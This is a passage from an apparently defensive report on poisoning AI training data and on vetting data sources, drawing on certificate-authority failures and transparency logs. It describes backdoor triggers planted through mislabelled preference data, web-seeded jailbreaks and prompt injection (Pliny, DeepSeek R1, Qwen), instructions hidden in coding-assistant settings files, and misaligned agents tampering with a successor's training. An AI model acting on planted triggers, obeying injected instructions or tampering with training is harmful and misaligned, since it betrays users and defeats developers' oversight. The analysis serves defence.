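| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Pretraining alone left a clear bias, but clean instruction tuning removed most of it from the larger model. The poison in the table was labeled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. When the team removed the labels so that the text looked more like ordinary comments, the bias in the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but 1.3 billion parameters is far below frontier size, and a bias between two brands differs from a backdoor.

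The study found no way for an attacker to poison training data through advertisements. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl data, because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that the extractor can't read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on their own pages and which a crawler would collect like any other article.

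The inclusion estimate has other limits. It is based on one set of filters, and frontier developers use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser. The researchers also identified comment sections from each page's code, so they may have counted some sites that would block an automated poster.

The obvious fix is to remove comments before the text enters the corpus. WordPress, a popular publishing system, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so a few well-designed extraction rules would cover most of them. The paper also suggests comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. Removing every comment would lose some of the informal writing that the Comma models lacked, so the developer may want to keep older comments from sites with good moderators. Outsiders write nearly everything on a forum or question-and-answer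 site, so the developer has to decide which accounts to trust.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest staff

Someone with a newspaper editor's password can publish under the newspaper's name, and stripping out the comments won't prevent this. Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains and timed edits doesn't estimate this risk because it deliberately excludes attacks that break into a website. They note that such attacks would only raise an attacker's chances.

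A delay should work fairly well against an intruder who publishes a new article, because readers or staff will probably notice it and the publisher will take it down. It works less well if the intruder alters an old article that few people read. To catch such changes, a developer could compare each page with an earlier copy and have someone review any substantial change to an article more than, say, a year old before accepting it. Publishers rarely change articles that late, so this wouldn't create much work.

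A dishonest editor is harder to stop, because nobody will reverse a change the editor was authorized to make. The best protection is to require a second person to approve each article and to cap how much text any one account can contribute. The approval rule would force the attacker to recruit a colleague, and the cap would force the attacker to work slowly.

A developer who puts a code host such as GitHub on its list has approved everyone who opens an account there, so an attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Programmers also copy one another's files without much checking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides malicious instructions in the settings files of AI coding assistants, which programmers often share in public repositories. The attack works when an assistant reads the file and doesn't involve training, but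 a crawler gathering code would collect the same files. A safer list would name individual repositories, fix each one at a reviewed version, and require a new review when its maintainers change.

### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

The best-known claim of a real attack is that Pliny the Liberator's text on GitHub taught DeepSeek R1 to drop its safeguards. The evidence for this is much weaker than Banerjee and Aarne imply when they present it as a successful backdoor.

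*Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), describes a prompt that mentioned Pliny by name and asked R1 to behave like the models Pliny had "liberated". R1 did so without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned the behaviour from Pliny's own GitHub repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

That is a reasonable guess, but the post doesn't report any inspection of DeepSeek's training data or any confirmation from the company. It also doesn't report the obvious control test of sending R1 the same request without Pliny's name. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media. Or the request might have worked on its own, as many jailbreaks do on models that nobody has poisoned.

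It is also unclear whether this was poisoning. The repository was an open collection of jailbreaks that people could use directly, and a developer could train on it without anyone having planned it. There is some evidence of planning in a related case. The technology news site The Stack quotes Pliny as claiming to have "seeded" instructions on the internet months before using them against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. But that model found the text with its search tool, and Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while working. He added that the text could become poison if a model trained on it.

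Reese and colleagues wrote their report at the end of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, nearly a year after the DeepSeek post. They state that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and they found no coordinated attack when they tested models from public repositories. But they could have missed attacks, because they also found that their detection methods work poorly on large language models.

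It seems plausible that R1 trained on Pliny's repository, but nobody has shown that it did, or that the repository caused the behaviour. DeepSeek could check its records to find out whether the repository was in the training data. Outsiders could give R1 the opening of a distinctive file from the repository and see whether it can continue the text, as DFRLab did with Llama and RT's articles, though a failure wouldn't rule out training. Whether or not R1 trained on the repository, an allowlist that included all of GitHub would have let it in.

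### Labels and ratings

AI developers often get post-training data from vendors. When they approve a vendor, they are trusting its workers to be honest and the vendor to catch any who aren't.

Preference data is a tempting target because the developer trains the model to imitate whichever answer workers preferred in each comparison. Reese and colleagues summarise two studies in which some of the choices were malicious. In the first, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, an attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data to plant a trigger that unlocked harmful answers in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The second used direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains on the comparisons directly, and found that 0.5% could be enough.

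Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons from a vendor whose 200 workers each supply 500, or 0.5% of the total. One dishonest worker could be enough to poison the simpler method, while poisoning the other would take ten working together. These shares are much larger than those in the pretraining experiments, but a vendor's worker also has far more control over what reaches the model than someone posting on the web.

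The developer can require the vendor to record who made each choice and to limit each worker to, for example, 0.1% of the data. It can also give the same comparison to several workers and investigate anyone who often disagrees with the rest about harmful answers. These checks matter because inspecting the finished data may not work. In the second study, simple methods for spotting unusual data failed to stop the attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe another attack on post-training data, called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poison even when given an exact description of the attack.

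They also suspect that developers vet post-training data less carefully than web data, because developers expect attacks from the public and may overlook contractors. That may not be true of every company, and the public summaries of training data don't cover how carefully companies check vendors.

Ordinary users can influence post-training too. If a developer trains on users' ratings, an attacker could prompt a chatbot to give biased answers and then rate those answers highly. Banerjee and Aarne mention this route but give no figures. The developer could limit how much each account contributes, but an attacker can open many accounts. It would be wiser to have paid reviewers check a pattern in the ratings before training on it.

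### Synthetic text

The safety of synthetic text depends on the model that wrote it and on what that model was given to read, though developers may be inclined to trust the text because they made it themselves. In the rephrasing tests in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, harmful content from planted jailbreaks survived in 70% of documents, while the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rephrasing therefore broke most of the backdoors but left much of the harmful text in place. The rewritten documents also look like the developer's own work, so someone who later tries to remove a bad source might miss them.

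A compromised model could also pass on its own behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small "teacher" model passed its backdoor to a larger "student" model with a success rate close to 100%. The attackers designed the student's training to copy the teacher's internal workings, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor would spread as easily through ordinary synthetic text. It is still a good reason to be careful with teacher models from outside the company, especially if their training data is unknown.

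The developer should put each model that generates training data on the list as a source. Every synthetic document would then need a record of the model version that produced it and the original text the model used. If either turned out to be poisoned, the developer could find all the documents that came from it.

### Changes inside the developer

An allowlist also works only if the model trains on the data that was approved. An employee with the right access could add a source to the list, alter a file after someone approved it, or change the settings so that one source appears ten times as often. Such an employee can also study the company's filters and write poison that gets past them.

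Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security rules and give a business reason for unusual access. They treat misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, as a separate threat. Developers already use AI to write code and increasingly want it to do research, which could give such an agent a chance to tamper with its successor's training.

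Hashes work well at this stage. A developer can record the hash of every file when it approves the data and check it again when training starts. Any mismatch is suspicious, since nobody should be editing approved files. The developer should also hash the allowlist, the filter settings and the mixing weights, and check them the same way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extending this to the model by signing each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Otherwise an insider could train a poisoned model separately and swap it in.

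A hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it. If the attacker is the person who approves the files, the poisoned files will still match their hashes. The developer therefore needs two people to approve any change to the list or the data, and a log that neither of them can edit. These rules should apply to executives too, even when they are in a hurry to start a training run.

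## What happened when trusted certificate authorities failed

Nobody has published a record of how often trusted data sources fail, but certificate authorities (CAs) have a public record of failures going back fifteen years. Intruders have broken into them, partners have abused their powers, and some CAs have lied to the browser makers that trusted them. No yearly audit exposed any of the cases below. Outsiders found most of the failures, and several had lasted more than a year.

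### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. The security company Fox-IT investigated its collapse in 2011 and published two reports, Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, and Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*. Together they give this sequence:

- **17 June:** An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers.
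- **1 July:** The intruder reached the part of the network that held the eight servers for issuing certificates, and eventually controlled all eight.
- **10 July:** The intruder issued the first fraudulent certificate.
- **19 July:** DigiNotar's staff repaired a broken automatic check, which immediately found certificates that were missing from the company's office records.
- **4 August:** Someone began using a fraudulent certificate for Google's sites on a large scale in Iran.
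- **28 August:** A Gmail user in Iran asked about a browser warning on a Google support forum.
- **29 August:** DigiNotar revoked, or cancelled, the certificate.
- **3 September:** The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed.
- **20 September:** A court declared the company bankrupt.

DigiNotar knew about the fraud for 40 days before the public did. Its staff revoked 128 certificates on the first day and another 204 over the next eight, and by the end of July they believed the incident was over. On 28 July the company had found evidence that computers in Iran were checking fraudulent certificates, but it didn't report the break-in to the police until 5 September. Fox-IT eventually counted 531 fraudulent certificates, in names that included Skype, Facebook and the CIA, and warned there could be more. DigiNotar had no record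 of the certificate used in Iran.

Whoever held the Google certificate could intercept traffic between users and Google, read their email and collect their passwords. Fox-IT found 298,140 internet addresses that had connected this way, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others appeared to belong to services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several can share an address and some old browsers left no record.

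The long general list of trusted CAs had let the attack through, but Google's Chrome browser caught it because it had an extra rule for Google's own sites. Chrome accepted certificates for those sites only from particular CAs, and DigiNotar wasn't one of them. This technique, called pinning, amounts to a short allowlist for a few valuable names. A developer could do something similar with training data by naming in advance the few sources it will accept on subjects where a planted claim would be most harmful, such as drug doses.

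Another part of the clean-up also used an allowlist. Browsers can check with a CA whether it has revoked a certificate, and DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of, as the technical standard allowed. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates that DigiNotar knew to be valid. This disabled every unknown fraudulent certificate for browsers that made the check.

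On 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in, DigiNotar passed its last audit, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system met two European standards for CAs. Prins found a weak password that opened all the issuing servers, outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines Fox-IT examined. Frantzen (2011) reports in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* that the Dutch telecoms regulator later concluded that DigiNotar had broken one of those standards on several points, as well as Dutch law.

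The company's physical security, by contrast, was excellent. Its servers stood in a highly secured room, and Ryan Hurst, a security specialist who consulted for DigiNotar in the 1990s, recalls on his blog Unmitigated Risk that one of its data centres still had anti-tank barriers from the Second World War around it. These protections didn't stop the intruder, who came in over the network. The exception was the smartcard needed to activate one group of signing keys. It reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, and without it the intruder could not have used those keys.

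DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder tampered with the logs, so investigators could never show they had found every fraudulent certificate. As a result, none of the company's certificates could still be trusted. A website's edit history has the same weakness if someone who controls the site can rewrite it. A developer should keep its own dated copies of important sources so that it can work out which text an intruder changed and keep the rest.

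### Partners with too much power

In March 2011 an intruder used an Italian reseller's password to obtain nine fraudulent certificates from Comodo, then one of the largest certificate authorities. The password was enough because Comodo let resellers check applicants on its behalf. The certificates covered login pages and other sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla. The request came from an Iranian internet address, according to Bassill's *DigiNotar*.

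Comodo said it noticed the break-in within hours. It revoked the certificates and told the browser makers, which blocked those certificates and continued to trust Comodo. Fox-IT later found a signature on a DigiNotar server that had also appeared in the Comodo break-in, so the same person may have attacked both companies. Comodo survived, unlike DigiNotar, partly because it knew exactly what the intruder had taken and said so quickly.

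Unlike Comodo's reseller, which could only approve requests for certificates, the Egyptian company MCS Holdings could issue them. CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain, gave MCS an intermediate certificate in March 2015. MCS promised to use it only for domains it had registered, but no technical restriction enforced this. MCS put the certificate's key into a device that intercepts encrypted traffic on a company's own network, and the device began producing certificates for whatever sites people visited, including Google's.

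Pinning exposed this too, within days, when an MCS employee browsed the web with Chrome. Google believed that the certificates had never left MCS's test network and found no sign of abuse, but it still stopped trusting CNNIC, with a temporary exception for existing customers. Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates, objecting that CNNIC had given unlimited power to a company with no documented procedures and had not supervised how the company kept the key. A yearly audit could not have caught this, because the intermediate certificate was only days old.

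Publishers also delegate. A newspaper may run a news agency's articles automatically or let a marketing company fill one section of its site. A developer that approves the newspaper without asking who these partners are approves them too. The developer should find out who can publish through a source without the owner's review, then vet those partners separately or exclude their pages.

### Deception and hidden ownership

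WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, issued a certificate for GitHub's domain in June 2015 to a man who controlled only a small part of the site. He told WoSign about the mistake, but WoSign didn't tell Mozilla. GitHub's security team alerted Google in August 2016, and a public investigation followed.

Mozilla's investigators concluded that WoSign had also backdated certificates. From the start of 2016, browser makers banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated signing method. WoSign kept issuing them and dated them December 2015. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, and for months denied or failed to disclose the purchase. Mozilla and Google rejected new certificates from both companies and later stopped trusting the companies altogether.

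Nobody has shown that an attacker used any of these certificates, and the original mistake over GitHub was probably fixable. The browser makers acted mainly because they could no longer believe what WoSign told them. A root program relies on a CA's own account of most incidents, and a developer who asked a publisher whether a break-in had affected its archive would likewise rely on the publisher's answer. If a source lies about one incident, the developer can no longer judge the next one.

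Browser makers stopped trusting TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, without proof that it had issued a bad certificate. In 2022 two academic researchers, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, reported that TrustCor shared officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had paid app developers to include code that secretly collected users' data. The *Washington Post* also reported links to a contractor that sold surveillance equipment to US agencies. TrustCor denied any continuing connection, but its answers didn't satisfy Mozilla, which decided that a CA must not have close ties to a distributor of malware and dropped TrustCor. Microsoft and Google dropped it too.

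That decision was sensible, though hard on TrustCor if its denials were true. A CA's audit tests how it issues certificates and gives little evidence of whether its owners might one day want to misuse them, so waiting for proof would have meant waiting for an attack. The case for acting without proof is even stronger for training data, because a developer might never recognise an attack. Developers would have to do what Reardon and Egelman did and compare the company registrations, directors and technical records of businesses that claim to be separate.

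### Years of poor practice

In September 2015, Google discovered that Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency (CT) logs, which are public, searchable lists of issued certificates. Symantec explained that employees had been testing its systems, and it counted 23 test certificates in its first review. Google found more after a few minutes of searching. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real domains, plus 2,458 for domains that didn't exist.

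In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more improper certificates, this time from one of Symantec's partners. By March, Google had concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were suspect because Symantec had supervised its partners poorly. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong and that no consumer had been harmed. Both may have been right, since Google was counting certificates that nobody had checked properly, while Symantec was counting only those with proven faults. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, and Chrome finished phasing out its trust in Symantec's certificates in late 2018.

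Entrust's errors were less dramatic. In 2024 it turned out to have issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to its published rules. The omission posed no obvious danger to users, but Entrust was required to revoke the certificates within days and at first declined to. That June, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of failures and broken promises to improve over several years. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions.

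Google gave almost the same reasons in May 2025 for distrusting two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It again relied on problems that the CAs had disclosed in public incident reports and then failed to fix.

Root programs may remove a CA over paperwork because they use errors that are easy to see, such as a missing link, to estimate how the CA handles problems that are hard to see, such as a stolen key. A developer could judge data vendors in the same way. A vendor that repeatedly delivers files with missing worker records, and promises each time to fix it, probably isn't catching dishonest workers either. A single late report is weak evidence of such a problem, but the evidence gets stronger if late reports continue for several years.

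### Test certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the locations of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Under the right conditions, someone with the matching keys could have impersonated the service and seen which sites people were visiting. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and that the keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack.

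The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025, about a year and a half after the first was issued. Cloudflare, which monitors those logs for its customers, admitted that it should have noticed them. Its alerts had not properly covered this kind of certificate.

### eMudhra's guessable keys

The most serious case of 2026 began on 30 April 2025, when eMudhra, an Indian CA, created eight intermediate certificates with guessable secret keys. Six of the certificates were for websites and two were for signing software. Each key should have been a random number from a range of about 2<sup>384</sup> possibilities, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4. MK reports in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* that the security researcher Scott Helme recovered all of them from the public certificates in less than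 a second on a laptop.

eMudhra blamed a faulty script that had produced weak keys alongside the proper ones, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Staff then used the weak keys by mistake, as the company explained in Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026).

A researcher known only as Wayne reported the problem on 17 October 2026, nearly 18 months after eMudhra made the keys, and proved it by signing a short message with each key. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) times the report at 18:05 UTC and confirms that anyone could have impersonated any website. Chrome had blocked the six website certificates by 19:45.

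eMudhra said that none of the eight had ever issued a certificate to a customer, and that the public logs supported this. That is less reassuring than it sounds. An attacker who had guessed a key could have made certificates without touching eMudhra's systems, and would have had no reason to log a certificate meant for software that doesn't check the logs. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the absence of evidence is weak.

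eMudhra announced within days that it would close its website certificate business (Otto's *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (2026)). It also hired the accountants KPMG to review the incident (webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026)). Google, which had already removed one eMudhra root, still announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from the other after 16 November (Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*). Google's reason was that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more of the company's CAs lost their certificates and that Microsoft also withdrew its trust.

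These removals also disrupted legitimate websites. Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident record links to complaints that two Indian government websites, one of them for registering small businesses, would no longer load. The sites' operators had done nothing wrong except choose eMudhra as their supplier.

A blameless CA can also lose trust when a technology it uses becomes unsafe. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 2026) announced that, because of emerging attacks, Chrome would stop trusting all CA keys of a common type, P-256, on 15 March 2027. Affected websites will need new certificates. An AI developer might similarly have to drop a whole kind of source, such as pages with open comments, if attackers learned to exploit it, even if most of the sites were well run.

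### Who caught each failure

| Case | Cause | Who or what caught it | Time unseen | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo's reseller, 2011 | Stolen reseller account | Comodo's own staff | Hours | Nine fraudulent certificates, no proven interception |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intruder on the network | Internal check for some certificates; pinning in Chrome and a user's report for the one used in Iran | 9 days; 49 days | Interception of traffic from about 300,000 addresses |
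| CNNIC and MCS, 2015 | Partner misused its power | Pinning in Chrome | Days | None known outside MCS's own network |
| Symantec, 2015 to 2018 | Careless testing and poor supervision of partners | Google and an independent researcher, using CT logs | Years | None known |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Faulty checks, false dates, hidden purchase | GitHub, then a public investigation | 14 months for the GitHub certificate | None known |
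| TrustCor, 2022 | Doubts about its owners | Academic researchers and a journalist | Unclear | None known from its certificates |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking | Review of public incident reports | Many separate faults | None known |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking | Review of public incident reports | Many separate faults | None known |
| Fina, 2025 | Unauthorised test certificates | Outsiders, using CT logs | About 18 months | None known |
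| eMudhra, 2026 | Guessable keys | An independent researcher | Nearly 18 months | None known |

Outsiders made most of these discoveries because they could inspect the certificates without the CA's permission. Many also had a reason to look, since Google and GitHub were protecting their own names. But eMudhra's certificates were public for almost 18 months before anyone tested the keys, and Fina's were in searchable logs for about as long. Publishing a data allowlist would bring the same benefit only if someone had the time, the tools and a reason to check it.

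The two cases that insiders caught were also discovered faster than any other except MCS. DigiNotar's check compared the certificates its servers had issued with the orders in its office, which should have matched. A publisher could similarly compare the articles on its site each night with those its editors had approved, and look into any page that appeared only on the site. DigiNotar's check was broken on the day it was first needed, so a publisher would also have to make sure its own kept working.

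### Why audits missed so much

After DigiNotar failed, contributors to Mozilla's policy mailing list argued about what to do with its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would continue to accept the firm's reports. Another contributor, Jean-Marc Desperrier, thought the answer depended on what had gone wrong. If a CA with serious faults could pass a proper audit, Mozilla needed better tests. If DigiNotar had misled the auditor, CAs needed to face penalties for lying. Rejecting the auditor would make sense only if it had done poor work.

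Lucas Adamski proposed that Mozilla suspend auditors without waiting for an explanation. An auditor would be suspended for six months after a break-in at a CA it had approved, for a year after a second and for life after a third. This would give auditors a strong reason to check more thoroughly, but it would also punish careful auditors for bad luck and might lead the best firms to refuse risky clients. A contributor called Ian G doubted that Mozilla could ever judge an audit, because only other auditors had the expertise and they would protect their industry. He also recalled an earlier failure at Comodo, where the audit report had described the problem "in black & white" and nobody had acted on it.

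Mozilla eventually stopped accepting reports from one auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, in 2016. The office had audited WoSign without detecting several of its problems. Mozilla took longer to act on Schultze's other idea, that CAs should disclose more of what the auditor did. Its rule requiring detailed reports starts with audit periods beginning in July 2027, almost 16 years after the suggestion.

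Hurst gives several reasons why audits miss so much. The auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists. They test a small sample of records supplied by the CA that is paying them. Each audit also covers a past period, and the CA's systems may change thousands of times before the next one.

The eMudhra case is a good test of the yearly audit because the fault lasted so long. Audits are yearly and have a publication deadline, so a report covering the day eMudhra made the keys should have been out by the end of July 2026, well before Wayne came forward in October. Either the auditor missed eight keys that a laptop could guess in a second, or the auditor found them and nobody acted.

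A program could have tested those keys on the day eMudhra made them and every day after. This is a strong argument for automating any check a computer can do, on certificates or websites.

### One weak authority, every website

Any CA in the root store could issue a certificate for any site, so the safety of the largest websites depended on the least careful CA. Google had never been a customer of DigiNotar, MCS or Fina's counterparts elsewhere, and its security team had no control over how such companies guarded their keys. The failure of DigiNotar, a small Dutch business, put Gmail at risk for 49 days in a country where the company had little reason to operate.

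Small CAs are a particular problem because they add as much risk as large ones but much less benefit. Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* points out that some issue only dozens or hundreds of certificates a year but are trusted as much as CAs that issue millions. Hurst recommends regularly reviewing whether each CA is worth its risk and limiting what each can do.

Browser makers have sometimes imposed such limits. In 2013, after a branch of the French government's CA issued unauthorised certificates for Google's domains, Google restricted that CA to French domains such as those ending in .fr. Limiting a data source by subject would be less precise, because software can check a domain name's ending exactly but can only estimate an article's subject. It would also do little against a backdoor hidden in an article on the permitted subject.

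CAs can also sign one another's certificates, which makes it harder to remove a bad CA. Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, had signed copies of all eight of eMudhra's weak certificates. Distrusting eMudhra's own root would therefore have left a second path of trust through Sectigo, which revoked its copies a day after eMudhra did. Grindal and colleagues cite the researcher Specter's view that such links make it practically impossible for an individual user to distrust a single CA. Similarly, dropping a propaganda site from an allowlist doesn't remove its articles from the training data if newspapers on the list have reprinted them.

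### When root stores disagree

Differences between root stores hardly affect ordinary browsing, but they matter much more when a CA fails. Microsoft's store included Fina's root, but the stricter stores of Google, Apple and Mozilla did not. Before anyone discovered the failure, an attacker with one of Fina's certificates could have fooled Windows programs that relied on Microsoft's list, but Chrome and Firefox on the same computer would have rejected the certificate.

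The stores also react at different speeds. After Wayne's report on eMudhra, Chrome blocked the website certificates in 100 minutes and Firefox in just under five hours. Apple took until 19 October and Microsoft until 20 October. These were all quick responses to a report that arrived on a Saturday, but anyone who had learned of the keys could use them in the meantime. *Hindustan Times* warned that much non-browser software might remain exposed after that, since programs often carry their own copy of a root list and rarely update it.

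AI developers would face the same delays when they use one another's data. A developer that trains on a dataset filtered by another company in effect adopts that company's allowlist, including sources the developer would have rejected. If the company later removes a source from its list, old copies of the dataset will still contain that source's data. Developers who share data should record which list they used to filter it, and which version, and tell one another when they remove a source.

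### Failures that nobody found

Hurst calculates that a major distrust of a CA has happened every 1.23 years on average, or about 0.8 a year. If root stores contain about as many organisations as the 55 CAs in the CA/Browser Forum, roughly 1.5% of them lose browsers' trust each year:

(1 ÷ 1.23) ÷ 55 ≈ 0.015

This figure is crude, because the number of trusted CAs has varied and a distrusted CA may not have endangered anyone. But these organisations had passed a long admission process and yearly audits. If listed websites failed at the same rate, a developer with 1,000 of them would have to remove about 15 a year. News sites and forums would probably fail more often than CAs, whose whole business is security.

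The true failure rate could be much higher, since only discovered failures can be counted. The Google certificate from DigiNotar was discovered because someone used it against hundreds of thousands of people, and Google's own browser had a special rule for Google's sites. A similar certificate for a small bank, used against ten customers, might have gone unnoticed. Public logs have since made certificates much easier to check, so the many cases since 2015 may partly reflect better detection rather than worse CAs.

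The same bias makes audits look worse than they are. If a CA replaces a weak password because an auditor is coming, no incident follows and nobody writes a report. The list of failures also leaves out the applicants that root programs turned away. The cases show that audits often miss serious faults, but not how many they prevent.

Known failures would undercount actual failures far more for training data, because nobody is positioned to notice a poisoned article the way a domain owner can notice a certificate they didn't request. A data allowlist could run for years without any known failures and still have let poison through.

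## Public logs that let outsiders catch a bad source

Outsiders found several of the failures among certificate authorities (CAs) by searching the public Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. A similar log for training data could let a newspaper see which of its pages an AI developer had collected, and object to any it never published. The log would help much less if the newspaper had published the harmful page itself.

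### How a certificate gets into a log

Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. A CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then makes a precertificate, a draft with all the details of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA needs a draft because the log's receipt has to go inside the final certificate.
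2. The CA submits the draft to several logs. Each log accepts only certificates that lead back to a CA it recognises, which keeps out junk.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. For a newer type of log, Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* sets the limit at one minute.
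4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website's owner.
5. The log's operator adds the new entries to a structure called a Merkle tree and signs a single hash that covers all of them.
6. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days normally needs two, and a longer one needs three. They must come from at least two different log operators, or Chrome rejects the certificate.
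7. Monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates issued in their names.

CAs cooperate because a certificate without timestamps is almost useless. Chrome requires the timestamps for certificates issued after April 2018, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. Firefox adopted the same rule on desktop nearly seven years later, according to Keeler (2025), *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

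A timestamp is only the log operator's promise, so someone has to check that the operator kept it. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a Google system that tests whether each log is online, contains the certificates it should and has kept its old entries unchanged. Google's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* distinguishes this auditing from monitoring, in which a university, for example, would look for certificates in its own name that it had never requested.

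### A hash tree with four entries

The Merkle tree stops a log's operator from secretly rewriting old entries. Suppose a log has four entries, such as certificates or web pages. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left, called the top hash. The table shows what happens if someone later alters entry 2.

| Hash | What software computes it from | After someone alters entry 2 |
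|---|---|---|
| A | Entry 1 | Same |
| B | Entry 2 | Different |
| C | Entry 3 | Same |
| D | Entry 4 | Same |
| AB | A and B | Different |
| CD | C and D | Same |
| Top hash | AB and CD | Different |

The operator has already signed the old top hash and given it to other people. Anyone who kept a copy can see that the altered tree doesn't match it. To avoid detection, the operator would have to find a different text for entry 2 with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a sound hash function.

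An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 2, the operator supplies the hashes A and CD. The reader hashes entry 2 to get B, combines A and B to get AB, combines AB and CD, and compares the result with the signed top hash. The reader doesn't need to see the other three entries.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the top hash, AB, when the log had two entries. The log now has four entries, and the operator supplies CD, the hash covering entries 3 and 4. The monitor combines its saved AB with CD, and if the result equals the new top hash, the first two entries haven't changed. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different AB and the check would fail.

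These proofs stay short as the log grows, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. The number of hashes in a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries is at most log₂(*n*), rounded up, plus one, according to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. For a billion entries that is 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

But a short proof works only for an entry the reader already knows about. To be sure of finding every certificate for a domain, someone has to go through the whole log, as Hicks (2023) points out in *SoK*, a survey of transparency systems. Transparency.dev counts more than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013, so most domain owners rely on monitoring services.

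An operator could also keep two trees, showing an altered one to a chosen victim and the original to everyone else. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Readers can expose this by comparing the top hashes they received for the same number of entries, but the standard by Laurie and colleagues doesn't include a way to compare them. Laurie and colleagues accept that users must trust each log to some extent. Chrome's requirement for timestamps from two operators makes this deception harder, because both operators would have to cheat.

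### Logs nobody reads

A public log makes it possible to discover a bad certificate, but doesn't stop anyone from issuing or using one. Laurie and colleagues make this clear, and leave it to others to decide what to do once someone finds a bad certificate. Discovery can also be slow. Fina's unauthorised certificates were in public logs for about a year and a half before anyone reported them.

There is some evidence that publishing information can even weaken oversight. Hicks cites a study by Ferry and Eckersley of English local authorities, which the government had told to publish datasets instead of undergoing formal audits. They found that accountability got worse. Few citizens had the time or skill to go through the figures, which came with little explanation. They also found that publication can help in countries where official audits are corrupt, because it lets people bypass them.

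A developer that published a log and then cut back on its own checks would be making the same mistake. At least one organisation needs to be responsible for reading the log, with a budget for the work and someone to report problems to.

### Carlini and colleagues' proposal for datasets

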